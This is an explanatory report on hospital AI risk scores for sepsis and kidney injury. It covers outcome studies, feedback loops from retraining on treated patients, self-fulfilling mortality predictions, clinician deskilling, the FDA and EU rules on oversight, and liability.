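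Mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. There were 12.2 extra calls per 100 stays, so if the calls caused the whole improvement, about one in four saved a life. That would be a remarkably large effect for visits that seldom ended in a transfer to intensive care, and other changes probably contributed. The researchers credit staff education, greater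 awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls together.

The study does not show whether the same teams would have done as well with a simpler score, or with more calls from worried nurses. Answering this would require comparing hospitals that changed only the score with hospitals that changed only the response.

Another hospital used the same index but responded to it differently. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an alert prompted nurses and doctors on four general medical units to discuss the patient together. Patients exposed to this system were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response call, go to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. This hospital counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome to prevent, whereas the other organisation counted extra calls as part of the treatment.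 Both may be right, because an early visit by the team can prevent a crisis, and so can an early conversation that makes the visit unnecessary.

This hospital's result also comes from a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares patients whose scores fall just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold were 60, a patient who scored 61 would be much like one who scored 59, except that staff received an alert about the first. The result provides little evidence about patients far above the threshold, who are usually the sickest.

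A weak score may still help if a good response follows it. Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised project at one hospital in which patients had more days alive and out of hospital when staff used Epic's sepsis score, although the same model performed poorly in Michigan. Conversely, an AKI alert based on creatinine nearly always identifies a real rise in creatinine, but does patients little good without an effective treatment to prompt.

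### Comparing the studies

| | Setting | Comparison | What staff did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Five hospitals, with one known to include its ICU | Prompt with late or no confirmation | Confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated | 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation, adjusted |
| COMPOSER | Two emergency departments | Before and after | Nurses promised to tell a doctor at once for over half of alerts | 9.5%, compared with 10.3% before and 11.4% predicted |
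| SCREEN | Wards in five hospitals | Wards randomised to a starting date | Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients | 3.2% and 3.1%, but 15% lower risk after adjustment |
| AKI alerts | Six hospitals, 32% of patients in ICUs | Patients randomised | Ordered slightly more fluid and tests | No clear difference overall, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Automatic calls | Eleven hospitals | Before and after | Team attended 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3% | 18.6%, compared with 23.1% before |

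The AKI trial, which needed the least adjustment, found no overall benefit. AKI has fewer effective early treatments than sepsis, so this result does not prove that the benefits in the other studies came from weaker designs. But in both COMPOSER and SCREEN, most or all of the benefit appears only after the researchers estimate what mortality would otherwise have been.

Most of these patients were also outside intensive care. A ward patient may go hours between observations and may never have seen an intensivist, so an alert that prompts a call to a rapid response team can bring in clinicians who were not already looking after the patient. In an ICU, the nurse is already close by and the intensivist is usually on the unit. It is harder for an alert to help there, because it has to improve the decisions of people who are already watching the patient.

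Such an improvement would also be hard to detect. If a score achieved a valuable reduction in ICU mortality, from 8.5% to 7.5%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 23,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A unit that admits 1,000 patients a year would take 23 years to enrol that many, and few hospitals would still be running the same version of the software by then.

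## What long use does to the data and to clinicians

When a hospital uses a risk score for years, it also changes the records it uses to check and retrain that score. Suppose a model for acute kidney injury (AKI) flags 100 patients, 40 of whom will develop AKI unless someone intervenes. Another 10 cases occur among patients it does not flag. At first, staff do not respond to the alerts. Later, they learn to stop drugs that harm the kidneys and to correct low blood pressure early, which prevents some of the 40 cases.

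| Share of the 40 cases prevented | Flagged patients who develop AKI | Measured PPV | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| A quarter | 30 | 30% | 75% |
| Half | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Three quarters | 10 | 10% | 50% |

The model flags the same patients in every row, but its PPV is lowest where care is most effective. In the last row, an auditor would count 90 false alarms, although 30 of them were correct warnings that staff acted on. If the hospital switches the model off because of its 10% PPV, those 30 cases will no longer be prevented.

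van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call such a model "beneficial self-defeating". They suggest that this could shed light on a 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model, for which *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an AUROC of 0.63. That seems unlikely for sepsis. Prompt antibiotics seldom stop a patient from meeting the definition, and in many studies they are part of it.

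The developers' definition of the event therefore determines whether a good response makes an alert look false. Under circEWS, the Swiss model described earlier, a patient who has a high lactate and is receiving a drug that supports the circulation counts as having circulatory failure. If an alert sounds for a patient with a high lactate and falling blood pressure, it counts as false if fluid restores the pressure, but as correct if the doctor starts noradrenaline instead.

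A hospital can test how well its model predicts when nobody acts on the alert by hiding the alert for some randomly chosen patients, as the AKI trial did. If 40% of flagged patients develop AKI when the alert is hidden and 20% when it is visible, the model is as accurate as ever and responding to the alert prevents AKI. But withholding a warning is hard to justify once staff know it helps.

Calibration changes too. In the example, a model that predicts a 40% risk will seem to overestimate the risk once staff prevent half of the cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients to whom the change made no difference. The proof concerns only the outcome that the model predicts, so an AKI score could stay well calibrated for AKI and still lead to care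 that prevents deaths.

### Retraining on treated patients

A hospital can try to correct a model that overestimates risk by retraining it on recent patients. Suppose 100 patients a year have low blood pressure and slowly rising creatinine, and 40 of them would develop AKI if nobody intervened. Alerts halve that number. The model alerts clinicians when it predicts a risk above 30%, and the hospital retrains it every year on the previous year's records.

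| Year | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who develop AKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

The year 2 model correctly describes the year 1 patients, only 20% of whom developed AKI. But the rate was that low because of the alerts, which the retrained model no longer raises. Training on several years at once would reduce the swings, but the model would still underestimate the risk to an untreated patient.

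The best-known test of this problem in intensive care is a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. It covered models for AKI and for death. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), the team used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and simulated three situations:

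- a hospital retrains a model after using it,
- a hospital creates a new model after another has been in use, and
- a hospital uses two models at once.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models could worsen their own performance and that of other models.

One model can also make another less accurate. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain creatinine pattern used to die, and an AKI alert has reduced this to 20%. A mortality model trained on the newer records will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the AKI alert then goes offline, their risk will return to 30%, but the mortality model will still predict 20%. Hospitals that adapted version 2 of Epic's sepsis model to their own past patients may already be in a similar position, because doctors may have treated some of those patients in response to version 1's alerts.

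Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* warns that indiscriminate use and updating of predictive models will cause false alarms and unnecessary tests. Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients the predictions affected. This would help, but developers could not simply leave those patients out when they retrain a model, because in the example above that would remove every patient with the risky pattern.

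van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as the risk of AKI if nobody intervenes. To train one, developers need untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Once staff respond to nearly every alert, the few untreated patients may be those for whom treatment was too dangerous, or whose alert nobody saw.

The size of the problem in a real unit depends on how often staff act on the score and how much their actions help. Most of the AKI alerts in the six-hospital trial seem to have changed nothing for patients, and alerts like these have little effect on the records.

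### Predictions of death that confirm themselves

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 ICU patients an 80% risk of death, and 20 of them would survive with full treatment. Partly because of the score, doctors withdraw treatment from 50 patients, and all 50 die. If the doctors could not tell who would survive, about 10 of those 50 would have lived with full treatment. Of the 50 who stay on treatment, 10 survive, so the observed mortality across all 100 patients is 90%.

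The model now appears to have underestimated the risk. If the hospital retrains it and doctors withdraw treatment more readily at higher scores, the next rounds could look like this.

| Round | Predicted risk of death | Treatment withdrawn | Survivors | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 80 | 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

In every round, 20 of the 100 patients would have survived with full treatment. Real doctors would probably do better, because they can recognise some of the patients who could recover. Many withdrawals of treatment are also right for reasons that have little to do with the score, such as a patient's earlier refusal of a long stay on a ventilator.

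The usual checks would not reveal the harm. Suppose the unit has another 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and 20 of them die. If everyone receives full treatment, the model's AUROC across the two groups is 0.80. After the first round of withdrawals it rises to 0.85, because more of the high-risk patients have died, and the hospital would see this as an improvement in how well the model ranks patients.

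van Amsterdam and colleagues set out when this can happen. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows and reserves radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUROC stays high.

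Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad news depends on what the hospital did before and how it uses the score.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
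| Nobody treated | Low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |

An AKI alert that prompts a new preventive treatment belongs in the first row, and a mortality score that leads doctors to withdraw treatment belongs in the third. In the team's numerical experiments, a harmful policy could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment. However, the proof covers only a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and a hospital that used to treat all patients alike. ICU doctors have never treated all patients alike, so for ICUs the table is only a guide to what to suspect. The work also contains no data on patients whose treatment was withdrawn in the ICU, so it cannot show how often predictions of death are self-fulfilling there.

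The risk is greatest when treatment is scarce. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, when doctors may reserve ventilators for patients with a good predicted outcome. If one group has received worse care in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group. Doctors who withhold ventilators on that basis will then cause the outcomes the model predicted.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

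Years of use may also change the clinicians. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The software was on for some days and off for others. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

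The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to having help become less focused without it. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

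Over the same period, the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the heavier workload as another possible cause. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

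The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. A randomised trial had found that the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the Polish centres from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. Detection was therefore well below the expected rate with AI as well as without it. A change in the patients or the workload could explain this, but so could less attentive doctors, if the software made up for only part of what they missed.

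In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
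| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, but their trial does not rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for an average of two years by the last phase, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

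Training with AI might even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six doctors.

There seems to be no comparable evidence from intensive care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which considered all specialties, cites only the Polish study as evidence of lost skill, although its author selected the studies by judgement and may have missed others. A sepsis score takes over less of the work than polyp detection does, because the intensivist still reads the lactate and examines the patient. The skill most at risk may be noticing a slow change in a patient who has had no alert. A hospital could look for such a loss by comparing how quickly staff treat sepsis when the software is offline with how quickly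 they treated it before the score existed.

In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a group that includes intensive care staff in Rotterdam, object to the word "deskilling" and prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention elsewhere. This becomes unsafe if nobody can do the task when the tool fails or misleads, so they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

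### Why one session can mislead

Most of the experiments on reliance described so far lasted an hour or two. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating algorithm-assisted human decision-making over repeated algorithm exposure*, explain what such experiments leave out. They distinguish four effects, which are easiest to see in a trial that gives doctors the score at different times. The percentages in this example are invented.

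| Doctors | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Right decisions in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never have the score | Without | Without | 70% |
| Start in month 3 | Without | With | 76% |
| Always have the score | With | With | 72% |
| Lose it in month 3 | With | Without | 66% |

The immediate effect compares doctors who have just started using the score with those who never have it, and is a gain of 6 percentage points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with new ones, and is a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 2 points, which is what a hospital can expect from permanent use. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost access to the score with those who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which would be a sign of lost skill.

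A single session measures roughly the immediate effect, so it would show a gain of 6 points when the lasting gain is 2. It can also underestimate the benefit. If doctors lose 3 points at first because a display is confusing, but gain 8 as they learn to use it, a single session would lead evaluators to reject a tool that eventually helps.

A longer trial can also mislead if it switches the score on and off from patient to patient. If part-time use changes doctors as much as constant use does, the trial in the example would compare experienced users' results with the score (72%) and without it (66%), and again report a gain of 6 points. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about the randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. In their own data, AI seemed to raise adenoma detection from 22.4% to 25.3% of patients, but the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% before they began using AI.

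Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 of the 274 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose a design called the stepped double wedge, which includes the four kinds of doctor in the table. At each stage, some doctors start using the algorithm and others stop. The design needs many doctors because fewer of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect as the trial goes on. The effects also show only that behaviour changed. A shrinking gain could mean that doctors have started to accept all of the algorithm's output or to ignore all of it, so they recommend interviews to find out which.

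The design would be hard to use in an ICU. It assumes that a doctor's decisions depend only on that doctor's own exposure to the score, but intensivists share patients, and one without access may hear the score from a nurse or at handover. The algorithm must also stay the same throughout the trial, so a hospital that retrains its model every year would have to finish the trial before the next update or postpone the update.

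## Who is responsible for checking the score

A score and the people using it both change over time, so both need continued checking. The manufacturer, the regulator, the hospital and the clinician at the bedside each do part of this. In the United States, the regulator has a role only if the software counts as a medical device.

### When software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software only if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains these conditions with dozens of examples.

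| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The software analyses no medical images, and no signals or patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments |
| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single test result or a guideline |
| Recommendation | It supports a health professional's judgement without directing it |
| Review | It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software |

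The FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, but repeated measurements can count as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern is a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from serial troponin results, and software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. The FDA names no products, but the last description fits most of the sepsis alerts discussed so far.

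Kidney scores are harder to classify. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software reads a patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a set of routine blood tests that includes creatinine, and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. A tool that used the same panel to list ways of protecting the kidneys might also be exempt, but an alert that called for action within hours probably would not be.

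### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 edition, software for time-critical decisions failed both the recommendation and the review conditions, and a risk score for a specific disease failed the recommendation condition. The new edition drops the sentence about risk scores, removes time pressure from the general definition of a recommendation, and discusses automation bias only under the review condition.

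Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software matters. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that it expands the ways clinicians can use software that does not count as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find the rules looser for some risk scores but unchanged in practice for time-critical software.

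The FDA's text supports Gonzalez and Newberger. Software must meet all four conditions to be exempt. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still fails the review condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action.

The National Law Review reported that the 6 January text still mentioned time-critical decisions under the recommendation condition, perhaps by oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction deleting a reference to such decisions. The wording is still not entirely consistent, because the guidance's examples describe sepsis alarms as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", the recommendation or review condition, but a sepsis alarm is a device whichever one it fails.

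The rules are looser for slower predictions. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The agency's examples include risk scores.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood marker | The same, but for the next 24 hours |
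| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before surgery | Risk of death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not specify how far ahead a prediction must reach to qualify. An ICU score that estimated 90-day mortality once, from facts known at admission, might not be regulated. If doctors used it when deciding whether to continue treatment, it could still contribute to the deaths it predicted.

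The 2022 edition also warned that clinicians may be more prone to automation bias when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. The new edition omits this warning. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, listing several options did not protect physicians from poor advice, so the omission may not matter much.

### The clearance of Bayesian Health's device

On 30 April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, the commercial version of TREWS. The software uses 115 items from the patient's record and shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag.

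The FDA found Bayesian's software substantially equivalent to an earlier device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, although the two work differently. The ImmunoScore makes one prediction, for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, while Bayesian's software monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The evidence in the FDA's published summary concerns the software's accuracy, not patients' survival.

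The company's validation study covered 7,732 stays and emergency visits at four American hospitals. A computer ruled out the patients who were clearly free of sepsis, and doctors reviewed the records of all the others.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by stay | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2 to 84.6% |
| Specificity, by stay | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8 to 90.2% |
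| PPV, by flag | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0 to 13.2% |

Before the study, the company set a target of more than 80% for the lower end of the interval, for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity missed the target, but the FDA accepted the device based on its performance as a whole, including the results for individual flags.

The study counted a flag as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so a flag could count as correct even if the patient was already on antibiotics. The inputs include medicines and requests for specialist advice, which may reflect a doctor's suspicion. The summary gives no accuracy figure for the period before clinicians suspected sepsis, and no separate result for intensive care, where Dutta and colleagues found the Epic model least accurate.

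Bayesian Health (2026) says its product is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this type of clearance. According to CIDRAP, company officials also call it the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before clinical suspicion. The FDA's documents show that staff may use the device for patients not suspected of having sepsis, but not how often it flags patients before staff suspect sepsis.

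### What adjunctive use means

Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reproduces the FDA's description of this class of software, which is for "adjunctive use". Clinicians must not rely on the output alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis, and the device is labelled for use together with their assessment and other laboratory data.

If the woman with the falling blood pressure were flagged, her doctor would still need to examine her abdomen, read her results and consider other causes, such as a heart attack. The screen summarises factors that may have contributed to the flag, which can help the doctor avoid counting a result such as lactate twice.

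The software is also not for monitoring the response to treatment, so if the flag disappears after a litre of fluid, the doctor should not conclude that the fluid worked. A missing flag does not rule out sepsis either, since 48 of the 233 patients with sepsis in the validation study had no flag within the 24-hour window.

### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

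Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly, but they criticise how it divides responsibility. The supplier must make it possible for users to be aware of automation bias, while the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent people. The supplier can put a warning on the screen, but automation bias also depends on things the supplier does not control, including the individual doctor and workplace conditions such as the number of patients on a night shift.

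Awareness may not be enough, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed a chatbot's errors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also relaxed a related duty on organisations, which now need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among these products, so a high-risk sepsis score that counts as a medical device falls under the rules from 2 August 2028.

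The duties could still change before then. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, explains that the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to medical devices. But the European Commission can now limit those requirements where device law gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a separate Commission proposal would make the device rules the main framework. Until August 2028, European hospitals cannot assume that the scores they buy were designed with the AI Act's oversight duty in mind.

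### What a hospital can check

A regulator sees how a score performed in a study, but only the hospital can see how it performs on its own patients and what its staff do with it.

| Check | What to measure | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Sensitivity and PPV, using only scores from before the first culture, antibiotic or lactate order | The score mostly repeats what staff already suspect |
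| Threshold | Cases caught and false alerts at several possible thresholds | A threshold from another hospital is too high or too low |
| Alert load | Alerts per shift and minutes spent on each | Staff cannot check them all |
| Response | What staff did, and whether they already knew | Staff close true alerts unread |
| Drift | Alert rate, missing inputs and accuracy, month by month | A change in patients, equipment or care has affected the score |
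| Outages | Time without a working score, and how soon staff noticed | Staff mistake a silent system for a healthy patient |

A hospital can do the first three checks by running the software silently for a few months before going live. It can also estimate the alert load from published figures. Bayesian's device raised 1,895 flags in 7,732 stays and visits, or about one for every four. At that rate, a hospital with 30,000 stays and visits a year would get 20 flags a day, of which two or three would be correct. If each flag takes five minutes to check, staff would spend 100 minutes a day checking them. An ICU would probably get a disproportionate number of the flags because so many of its patients have abnormal results.

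Measuring accuracy in one ICU takes a long time. Even with 233 cases of sepsis, the company could measure sensitivity only to within about 5 percentage points. A unit with 50 cases a year would have a margin of about 11 points after one year. If sensitivity fell from 79% to 70%, the unit would typically need about three years of cases to be reasonably sure of detecting the drop. Hospitals that use the same software would therefore benefit from pooling their results.

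Problems with the inputs can show up within hours, long before anyone could calculate a new sensitivity. If the laboratory starts reporting lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L, for example, a result of 2 becomes 18. Software that does not convert the units will treat this nearly normal value as an extreme one, and the number of alerts could jump. A falling positive predictive value is harder to interpret, because it may mean that staff are preventing the condition.

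Bayesian, the manufacturer, shares responsibility for checking the score. Its plan includes monitoring the accuracy of flags after sale, investigating any decline and telling users how the device is performing. Hospitals should ask for those results. The FDA's database shows that the agency did not authorise a predetermined change control plan, which would have approved certain future updates in advance. A major retraining may therefore need a new application, and a hospital that finds a problem could wait some time for a corrected model.

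A plan for outages should start with the display. Bayesian's software runs in the cloud and shows only a high-risk flag, so a blank space could mean a low risk or a lost connection. Showing the time of the last calculation would let staff tell which. The hospital also needs to decide who tells staff about an outage, which patients they should check more often in the meantime, and how to handle alerts that arrive all at once when the system restarts.

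### When there is no time to decide

The FDA regulates sepsis alarms partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for them. Yet cleared devices are labelled for use by clinicians who weigh the alarm against other evidence. Regulation partly compensates for this lack of time by requiring the manufacturer to validate the software, test whether staff can use it and report harmful events, but it does not give clinicians more time at the bedside.

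A doctor can still catch some errors quickly without understanding the algorithm, by asking the nurse whether the patient is already on antibiotics or by feeling for a rigid abdomen. It also helps if the doctor can reverse the decision. Lowering a noradrenaline dose is easy, for example, but removing 2 litres of fluid from failing lungs takes time.

Clinicians are a weaker safeguard when the software misses a case, because they have no output to override. Only routine observation can catch these patients, so a hospital that reduces its checks because it has bought a sepsis monitor removes the protection these patients need.

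The Imperial College simulation showed that clinicians are an imperfect safeguard even when they have plenty of time. A hospital that relies on them to check its alerts should at least give someone the 100 minutes a day to do it.

### Liability

Medical liability rules vary between countries, but in many, an injured patient has to show that care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. A doctor can face a claim for following a score or for rejecting it.

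If the woman's doctor followed a sepsis flag, gave her a large volume of fluid and missed a heart attack, the flag alone would be a poor defence, because the label says not to use it as the sole basis for a decision. The doctor would be in a stronger position if the notes showed an examination, an ECG and a reason for thinking infection was more likely.

If the doctor rejects the flag and the woman does have sepsis, the record contains a timed warning that can look damning afterwards. But with a PPV of 11.7%, about seven or eight flags are wrong for every one that is right, so a reasonable doctor will reject most of them. A court reviewing a single missed case doesn't see the false flags that came before it. A short note such as "already on antibiotics" or "bleeding more likely, repeat lactate in an hour" would show that the doctor considered the warning, although writing 20 such notes a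 day takes time.

Fear of blame could lead doctors to treat every flagged patient, because harm from an unnecessary antibiotic is harder to trace than harm from a missed infection. The extra bowel infections in the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts may be an example of harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

The hospital and the manufacturer may share some of the responsibility. The hospital chose the threshold and the staffing, and it may have ignored signs that the score's performance was getting worse. The manufacturer may have designed the software badly or failed to disclose a weakness. FDA clearance does not settle these questions, since the FDA states in its letter that its decision does not mean the device complies with other federal laws. A patient may also find it hard to prove that the software misled the doctor. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias is difficult to establish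 in a given case, partly because nobody may know what the doctor would have decided without it. An estimate the doctor recorded before seeing the score would be better evidence, but few hospitals are likely to collect one.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes compensating injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. Patients would not have to establish whether the doctor, the hospital or the software was to blame, but the hospital would still need to find out to prevent similar injuries.
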